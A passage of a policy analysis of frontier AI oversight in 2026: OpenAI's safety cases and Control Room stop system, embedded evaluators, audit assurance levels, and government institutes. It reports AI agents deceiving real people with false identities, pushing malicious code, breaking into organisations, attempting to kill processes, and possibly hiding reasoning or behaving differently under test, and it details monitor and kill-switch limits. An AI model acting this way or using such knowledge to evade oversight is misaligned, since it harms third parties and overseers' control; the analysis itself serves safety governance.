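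The documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures. Staff and AI agents should check training data for tasks that reward cheating. Developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which they block the run. The automated graders that assign rewards should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because if they punished suspicious reasoning, the model could learn to stop writing it down while still acting on it.

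The review procedure is stricter than anything in the older frameworks. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how it works:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head of research or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
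4. If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a newly found security flaw, OpenAI must immediately start a plan to pause every run that depends on it.

The run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. This is useful because in most organisations training continues unless someone intervenes.

Separate vetoes help less than they seem to, because the reviewers work for the same company, read the same document, and may well miss the same flaw. The dissent report is probably worth more, since it gives somebody the job of disagreeing. Its value depends on whether people who write good dissents do well at OpenAI afterwards, which outsiders cannot yet see.

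OpenAI also makes the leaders of a run directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to incidents, and takes this into account in performance reviews. This gives them a reason to be careful, but could also tempt them to play down an incident. Two other rules make that harder. OpenAI wants tamper-proof records of what agents did, and employees can ask to see the originals during an investigation.

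### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

A written safety case cannot by itself stop a job, so in November OpenAI introduced a central system called Control Room. As Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs*, Control Room gives each job an identification number when a researcher starts it. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the software that runs the model, and the software checks whether the job still has permission to continue. Once Control Room has recorded a job as terminated, the software refuses all further requests from it.

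OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because research programs change constantly, and the people writing them could easily leave out a safety feature or break it. Every research job that uses agents must also be linked to an approved safety case. If Control Room breaks down, the software denies all requests. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this last rule initially covered frontier research and was to be extended to the rest within days, and that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system.

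The 35 seconds are the maximum delay between an instruction to stop and the end of the model's output. The delay exists because the software stores permissions briefly to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI wants to eliminate the delay, but that would save at most about 3% of the 18 minutes that passed before anyone was reviewing the alert in the September incident. Faster detection would save much more time, as would letting the monitor, itself an AI model, order a stop without waiting for a person. The Insider reports that the monitor can do this. False alarms will sometimes interrupt legitimate research as a result.

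Control Room also can't undo what a model has already done, such as sending a message. It only stops the model from producing more output, so it is a good safeguard against an agent that needs hours to do serious damage but a poor one against an agent that needs a minute.

### Rules for a company's own use

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal deployment, where employees give a model real work and much wider access. That access may include more of the internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

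OpenAI filled part of this gap on 18 November. It now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. During research, the company relies on isolation rather than on the model's good behavior. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out, so that it can find weaknesses first. Strict isolation would make the model useless for practical work, so once staff start using it that way, the safety argument has to depend more on alignment and monitoring. OpenAI monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

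The safety case changes when employees get access to the model. During research, the company can argue that the model could not do much harm even if it tried, because it cannot reach anything valuable. In internal deployment, the company has to argue that the model will not try, or that a monitor will stop it. These claims are much harder to support, and the company has little experience with the model when it makes them.

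The long-running model that published its contest entry is the best documented example. OpenAI paused staff access and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, since forgetting them was part of the problem. A new monitor follows the whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something forbidden. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company rated all the missed ones as low in severity.

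That rating is debatable. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. Aviation investigators study near misses because luck can't be relied on to prevent accidents. If an AI company ignores near misses when it rates incidents, its safety case will look stronger than it is.

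Under OpenAI's rules, decisions on whether protections are sufficient "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group, so the company has not publicly promised that every internal deployment will get that review. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's AI Act, covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to some large internal deployments in 2025. Companies have accepted more duties for internal use than they had a year earlier, but fewer than for release, although their own staff are the first to use each new model.

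### Companies that revise their own thresholds

The main criticism of all these arrangements is that the company sets the threshold, decides whether a model has reached it, judges the safeguards and can change the rules. The critics' best example is from February 2026, when Anthropic changed its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new policy no longer requires a pause when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

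Anthropic's central reason was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also pointed out that tests often fail to establish whether a model has crossed a threshold, that governments had not introduced the rules it had hoped for, and that no company can easily meet the highest security requirements on its own. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

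This reasoning is somewhat persuasive for misuse. How hard it is to get harmful help depends on the least protected model that can give it, so a pause at Anthropic would achieve little if a competitor's equally capable model were easy to jailbreak. But the reasoning does not apply to harm that starts inside the company. If Anthropic's own agents might break into other organisations during training, a pause prevents those break-ins whatever its competitors do. A policy could have dropped the pledge for misuse risks and kept it for risks from the company's own use of its models.

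Another weakness of the exception for a close race is that it suspends the commitment in the situation the commitment was supposed to make less dangerous. If four companies are within a few months of each other and all adopt the same rule, none has a significant lead, so none has to pause, even if all four believe their safeguards are inadequate.

OpenAI has a milder exception, which lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions limit the exception somewhat, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are met.

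Companies need to be able to revise their frameworks. A threshold written in 2023 may measure the wrong thing, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra is a good reason to add rules about conduct. A revision is most suspicious when it loosens a requirement that the company is about to miss. It would help if loosened rules applied only to models that the company had not yet started to train. Companies could then still act on what they learn, but would lose most of the temptation to loosen a rule to avoid missing it. Anthropic's change was at least public, and critics could object to it because they had a written promise to compare it with.

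Voluntary restraint continued after the pledge was removed. OpenAI later paused some of its training twice, and Anthropic delayed the start of training for new frontier models by six weeks. But restraint without a written promise is hard to predict, and the public has to hope that managers will make the same choice again when it means giving up more. California's attorney general is much more critical of OpenAI, alleging in a lawsuit described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development before safety.

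Outside checks would reduce the reliance on trust, and some are beginning. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo Research will examine four claims at OpenAI, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert safeguards during internal use and that any reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. These two claims are premises in OpenAI's safety cases, though the company still decides how to respond to the findings.

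Shared thresholds would go further, because no single company could quietly lower them. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to require companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a shared threshold. Crossing the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the model. To assess capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other tests.

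Perplexity saturates more slowly than a set of tasks. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that it is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values also come from its internal code, so nobody outside can verify them. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds and what part governments would play.

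## Independent evaluation

Most of what developers publish about safety is as hard to check as OpenAI's perplexity values. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publishing more would not solve this, because many details are confidential for good reasons and take an expert to interpret. They instead propose audits, in which a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information would check a company's safety claims and compare its practices with agreed standards. An evaluation may consist only of running tests on a model, but an audit also covers models that the company uses only internally, its information security, and how its managers make safety decisions.

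### What independence consists of

Developers readily call their outside evaluators independent, but independence depends on five things that can fail separately: who pays the evaluator, who sets the scope of the evaluation, what the evaluator can see, who decides what it may publish, and whether it is competent to do the work.

The most familiar worry about evaluators' independence is money. METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that it is funded by donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies. But AI companies give METR access to models and free tokens, the units of text for which customers normally pay. An evaluator that relies on a company for these has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the company pays it nothing.

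Companies also choose their evaluators. Suppose each auditor has a 70% chance of catching a certain weakness, and the auditors' mistakes are independent. A company that privately tries three auditors and publishes only the most favourable report then has a 66% chance of getting one that misses the weakness. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues want standard terms for every audit. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, and people to wait before moving between auditing and industry.

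An evaluation's scope is easy to overlook because a narrow question can have a true and reassuring answer. If a hospital asks an inspector to check only its fire doors, patients cannot learn anything about the operating theatres from the report, however good it is.

Public funding does not guarantee that an evaluator gets access to models. The British government funds AISI, but Kelly reports that Anthropic did not let the institute test its Mythos 5.1 model before the launch on 1 September, and that no organisation outside the United States had access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Britain's AI minister confirmed in October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that anyone who relies on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any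 outcome".

Evaluators can also have extensive access but be allowed to disclose very little. In the summer of 2026, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026) reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers of the summary could not judge how much was missing.

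Competent evaluation takes time as well as skill. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face breach. They had six days on site and so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which they said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". The investigators were capable and open about this problem, but the result is still weaker than if they had read the records themselves.

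### Four levels of assurance

Not every audit justifies the same confidence, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- **AAL-1** is about the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about the properties of a particular system. A good result makes an obvious weakness in that system less likely, but rules out very little about the rest of the company.
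- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and an examination of risks across the whole company. The auditor then has a reasonable chance of noticing that a well-tested product sits beside a poorly protected internal model.
- **AAL-3** goes further in the same direction. The auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted, which leaves less room for a company to mislead it, but does not yet exclude deception.
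- **AAL-4** lets the auditor rule out any deception by the company that would materially change the conclusions.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It describes the top two levels as technically and organisationally infeasible for now.

At AAL-4, an auditor must establish that the model it tested is the one the company runs, that the logs are complete, and that no other large training run is going on elsewhere. Interviews and documents can't establish any of this, because the company selects the documents and employs the people interviewed. In its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, for example, METR used internal papers, written answers and interviews with key employees, all of which came from Anthropic. METR could have caught a contradiction between them, but it would probably have missed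 a problem that nobody mentioned.

The auditor would need records that the company cannot alter and a way to account for all of the company's large computers. It would also need enough trained staff to use both, and the company would have to be willing to open nearly everything to people who may work with its competitors next year. Brundage and colleagues recommend funding research on these methods and testing them early at the leading companies.

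Even AAL-4 would only rule out deception by the company. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could still mislead both an honest developer and its auditor. In 2024 the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the science as too immature for outside evaluations to certify that a system is safe, and the assurance levels do not solve that problem.

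### When a finding expires

A correct audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to include the assumptions it depends on, and to expire automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

Suppose an auditor concludes that a safeguard would still be adequate for a model with m times the current time horizon. If the horizon doubles every d months, the margin lasts for:

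t = d × log₂(m)

With a margin of 50%, the finding stays valid for 4.1 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, but for only 2.3 months if it doubles every four. METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring assessed the system as it was on and before 21 July, and the public summary appeared on 22 October. OpenAI had been expanding the system even during the review, and by the time anyone outside could read the findings, the version they described no longer existed. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, so the public had no current assessment of the system.

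An expiry date alone is too crude, because findings go out of date at different rates. A finding about a model can become useless the day after publication if the company gives the model a new tool, while a finding about how the board handles safety decisions may hold for a year. AISI's 2024 paper lists events that should prompt new tests, such as a model overtaking the previous best during training, the addition of web search or a longer context window, and a new method of getting better performance from existing models. The last can happen without the developer changing anything.

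The weakness of expiry conditions is that the company is usually the first to know when one has failed. If it has to report the failure itself, the auditor again depends on the company's word. A fixed date is still useful as a backstop. Brundage and colleagues also propose continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

### METR's team inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to internal systems, records and staff. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, committed the company to embedded evaluation. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun work as embedded evaluators.

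The embedded team has office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The team has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work with other developers, but says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

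The terms for publication are fairly strong. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the content. In METR's study of Anthropic's pace, by contrast, Anthropic could redact anything non-public. The new terms are better as written, but no one can tell how narrow the categories are in practice until METR has published several reports.

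These rights do not extend to Anthropic's other evaluators. The company is developing three tiers of access:

1. Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. They receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
3. They have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second tier.

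METR is in the third tier and SecureBio is in the first. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after the review. For now, an unfavourable finding on biological weapons can reach the public only if Anthropic agrees.

Anthropic requires evaluators to have expertise, access, freedom to publish and independence, which it takes to mean that they own no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR largely meets this standard, apart from the free tokens. It is harder to see how Faculty does. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, is working with Anthropic on model evaluations and adversarial testing. Tom's Hardware reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards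 together. Even if Faculty's staff are honest, their parent company would have a lot to lose from a quarrel with Anthropic.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because no outsider can know a bank's risks as well as the bank does. It concedes that the parallel is imperfect. An important difference is that banks must accept examiners, while Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now proposes making embedded evaluators one of five principles of AI legislation, which could remove that choice.

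Another difference is team size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects a team with employee-level access to spend most of its time keeping up with an employee-level volume of documents. He would still rather have the arrangement than not, but he sees it as a pilot.

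### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman of OpenAI responded to Amodei in September by promising outside evaluators "employee-like access" as well. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Test four claims about whether models covertly subvert safeguards | OpenAI selects the staff it can interview and can withhold some material |
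| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce (six weeks) | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Examine the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

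This is a big improvement on the three days Apollo had to test Astra. Apollo will examine the two claims about internal use and detectable reasoning, as well as whether training rewarded subversion and whether strong tests can provoke it. Under the publication rules that thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not do in the summer.

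Another restriction is that Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a good reason for this, since a casual remark may be wrong. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which gives OpenAI some incentive not to refuse too often.

The rules on who may talk to whom are harder to defend. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule is most likely to discourage employees who know about a serious problem and suspect that managers would prefer to keep it quiet, and evaluators need to hear from those employees. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews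 with staff.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is perhaps the most serious gap, because a safety case often relies on staff following procedures, and tests of a model cannot show whether they do.

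Some of the harshest critics are former OpenAI employees. thezvi quotes three recently dismissed safety researchers who had been closely involved with the report on the Hugging Face breach. They regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after such a public promise. The researchers may have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support them on the central point.

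OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Each engagement starts from an agreed scope, and OpenAI gives the assessor what that scope requires. According to ITPro, this can include source code, training data, unreleased models and monitoring records.

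There is a good case for an agreed scope. An assessor with a precise question can finish in four months, and readers can see whether it answered the question. A team with access to everything may produce a long report on issues it came across by chance. Companies also worry that evaluators will pass secrets to competitors. METR had two notable security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either case.

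Confidentiality justifies locked-down laptops, background checks and redactions. It is a much weaker reason for restricting conversations between OpenAI's employees and assessors who have already signed confidentiality agreements and work on its premises, and it does not explain why the scope excludes compliance with OpenAI's own rules. These are useful collaborations with competent organisations, and they go beyond most earlier testing in access and publication, but they do not give assessors employee-like access.

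Of the four, Goodfire is the closest to a contractor. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying it for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down an offer of that size is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire may receive another, which gives it a reason to please potential buyers.

By the standards of Brundage and colleagues, METR's work at Anthropic appears to be approaching AAL-2. OpenAI's agreements give evaluators fairly deep access but a narrow view of the company, so they are probably closer to AAL-1. METR's team is more likely to find a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

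### Whether companies act on the findings

An evaluator can be independent in all five respects and still change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examines what happened after outside evaluations. Stephen Casper and his co-authors collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026 and containing 1,120 distinct findings. They classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks, and 179 of the findings met their criteria for significant risk.

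For 154 of those 179 (86%), they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company attributed it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented way, but only one case led to binding action.

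The study can't establish that companies ignored 86% of the problems. A developer may fix a weakness quietly, either to avoid alerting attackers or because its own staff had already found it. It may also withdraw the model for other reasons. If companies silently fixed half of the 154, that would still leave 77 significant findings, or 43% of the total, without a remedy. The true number could be lower or higher. The lack of documentation is also a problem because an evaluator who never learns whether a company fixed a flaw cannot check the repair.

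Casper also contributed to the paper on assurance levels, so the two works are not entirely independent evidence for auditing. His team's classifications also involve judgement, particularly about what counts as proportionate. But 154 out of 179 is a poor enough record that moderate disagreement about individual cases would not change the overall result much.

The study proposes requiring developers to respond to a finding, repair the problem and let someone verify the repair, as companies already must in fields such as medicines, transport and finance. A modest version would need no new institution. A developer could promise in its contract with an evaluator to answer each serious finding within 30 days and to let the evaluator publish the answer.

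### AISI's own incident

Outside evaluators often test models with the safeguards off, when the models are most dangerous. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran a cyber evaluation 122 times with seven frontier models to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that in ten of the runs an agent acted against real targets on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

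In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a widely available open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and left behind accounts that agents in later runs found and used. AISI reported no real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), AISI was surprised by the severity of the deception and is still unsure when the agents understood that their targets were real.

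AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, so they did not break out of anything. It had also switched off some safety filters. Its security staff contained the incident within about an hour of noticing unusual data leaving the research systems on 28 July, but the evaluation had started three days earlier.

Commercial evaluators had accidents too. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests in an environment provided by Irregular. The environment should have been sealed, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. OpenAI reported the same kind of error in Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models. A few specialist firms test models for many developers, so one firm's mistake can cause incidents at several developers.

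AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and set itself three conditions for restarting them. On 1 October the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that it had met them, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and that most testing could resume:

- It has tightened the controls on internet access.
- It monitors evaluations in real time, while they are running.
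- It has reassessed the design of the evaluations and the environments in which they take place.

The first control, removing real internet access, makes the agent a less realistic attacker, so the test may underestimate what it can do. AISI can simulate the internet, as it did when it tested Astra, but the model may then infer that everything is simulated. Real-time monitoring does not make the test less realistic, and it would probably have shortened the July incident the most.

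Each additional evaluator is another place where something could go wrong. If each had a 5% chance of a serious incident in a year, ten independent evaluators would have a 40% chance of at least one. This is a reason to hold evaluators to strict security standards, and a fair reason for developers to be careful about whom they admit. Brundage and colleagues propose a body that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies. AISI investigated its own incident and published an account, which is more than any rule required, but this self-investigation is much like the arrangement in AI companies that outside evaluation is supposed to improve on.

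### How much capacity would have to grow

There are few evaluators for the amount of work. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies with risk frameworks. Placing a resident team of six at each, like METR's at Anthropic, would take 72 people. If Krell is right that six is too few, teams of 20 would take 240.

Evaluators also need computing power, because AI agents do much of their searching and testing. ITPro reports that OpenAI's researchers each spend around $600 a day on AI tokens, and that some spend more than $7,000. The estimate below applies those figures to 250 working days and assumes that each evaluator costs $400,000 a year in pay and overheads.

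| | Pay and overheads | Computing at $600 a day | Computing at $7,000 a day | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 teams of 6 | $29 million | $11 million | $126 million | $40–155 million |
| 12 teams of 20 | $96 million | $36 million | $420 million | $132–516 million |

METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. That would pay for the cheapest version of embedded evaluation for almost two years, or the most expensive for less than two months, and METR has other projects to fund. Donations could therefore support limited embedded evaluation, but probably not a thorough version. The industry could easily afford a thorough version, since the price OpenAI reportedly considered paying for Goodfire would cover the most expensive one for almost ten years.

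At the higher rate, computing costs an evaluator several times as much as staff, and the cheapest source is the company being evaluated. Free tokens let an evaluator work as fast as the developer's researchers, but they also let the developer control the evaluator's pace. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. If all developers paid into a common fund and someone else distributed the money, an evaluator could buy computing without relying on free tokens from the developer.

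Evaluators can't replace AI assistance by hiring more readers. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic went through 141,006 evaluation runs to find its three incidents. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take about 13 person-years, or more than two years for a team of six. Sampling doesn't help much with rare events. Someone who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had a 2% chance of finding any of the three. Evaluators therefore need better AI tools for searching records, people to check what the tools flag, and some test of how much the tools miss.

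Independent evaluation may be limited more by a shortage of skilled people than by a lack of money. The best candidates often work for the developers. Long waiting periods between working in industry and auditing would protect auditors' financial independence but shrink the pool further. While the field is this small, shorter waiting periods with full disclosure may be the better compromise.

Time is the hardest resource for evaluators to get. In 2024 AISI described three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Tests with some manual work take one to two weeks, and the most thorough tests, which use expert attackers and sometimes include studies of human users, can take several weeks. Apollo's three days with Astra would not have been enough to complete and report even the automated tests. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1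 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so a thorough test of Mythos 5.1 could still have been running when Opus 5.5 came out.

More staff would shorten evaluation only to a point, because some tests need people to spend weeks using a model. Starting earlier would help more. An embedded team can examine versions of a model during training and finish most of its work before the company wants to release the model. An evaluator that receives the finished model a few days before launch has to hope that the company will wait.

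## Public institutes and law

A government's legal power to delay or stop the release of an AI model is separate from its powers to examine the model and publish the findings. An institute may have excellent access to models but no authority to delay a launch, and a minister may be able to block a model that nobody in the ministry has tested.

### Who can look, publish and stop

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can publish its findings, but it can examine models only when developers let it and cannot stop a release, so for now it has to rely on persuasion. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million in October. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and its work influences developers and other agencies. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI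 agency we need*, the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from its American counterpart. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the British government is examining stronger legal protections.

The American centre, CAISSI, also tests models by agreement. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer reports a slightly smaller gap, almost six to one, because it counts half of a $10 million government loan as income for this year.

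In June 2026, officials told CAISSI to stop issuing public reports while the government implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. It had not resumed publishing by November. In April, the White House had removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and his successor resigned within months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. This could bring the centre more influence and money, but it would also make unwelcome results easier to suppress.

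The EU's AI Office has by far the strongest legal powers of the three. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to take three increasingly severe steps, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes:

1. It can demand technical documents and other information from a developer.
2. If these are insufficient, or if its panel of scientists raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself and request access to the source code.
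3. It can require the developer to comply with the law or reduce a serious risk. In the extreme case it can restrict the model in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it.

The European Commission's AI Office has few people for this work. It employs more than 140, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit that evaluates models at 36. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people in the two units that handle compliance and the risks of advanced models, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If the two units kept growing by 40 a year, they would reach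 160 in 2029.

| | Look | Publish | Stop | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | With the developer's consent | Yes | No | About £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff |
| CAISSI (US) | With the developer's consent | Not since June 2026 | No | $10 million a year plus a loan, under a third of AISI's staff |
| AI Office (EU) | Can compel | Little so far | Yes, within the EU | Over 140 staff, 71 of them in the two enforcement units |

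The United States can also stop a model, but CAISSI does not make the decision. On 12 June 2026 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), the order required Anthropic to keep the models from foreign nationals, including its own staff abroad, and Anthropic responded by suspending them for everyone. Anthropic had examined the alleged jailbreak behind the order and said it exposed only minor weaknesses, comparable to those in other companies' models.

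The government lifted the controls after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 just because the government asked. The threat of an order may therefore be enough to delay a release.

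The government acted quickly, as critics of slow institutions want, but Transformer reports that CAISSI seems to have tested the model days before the order and that the results had little influence on the decision. CAISSI could not publish those results, so outsiders cannot tell whether 18 days was too long, too short or unnecessary. A power to stop models would be more useful, and harder to abuse, if officials had to base each decision on tests and publish at least a summary of the results.

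### General duties and codes of practice

Passing a new law may take two years. Legislators can avoid passing one each time AI changes by leaving the details to someone who can revise them faster.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A code of practice explains how developers can meet the requirements, and experts can rewrite it without asking the European Parliament to amend the law.

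Signing the code is voluntary. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, X accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has refused. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act, and Christoph notes that they can expect more requests for information.

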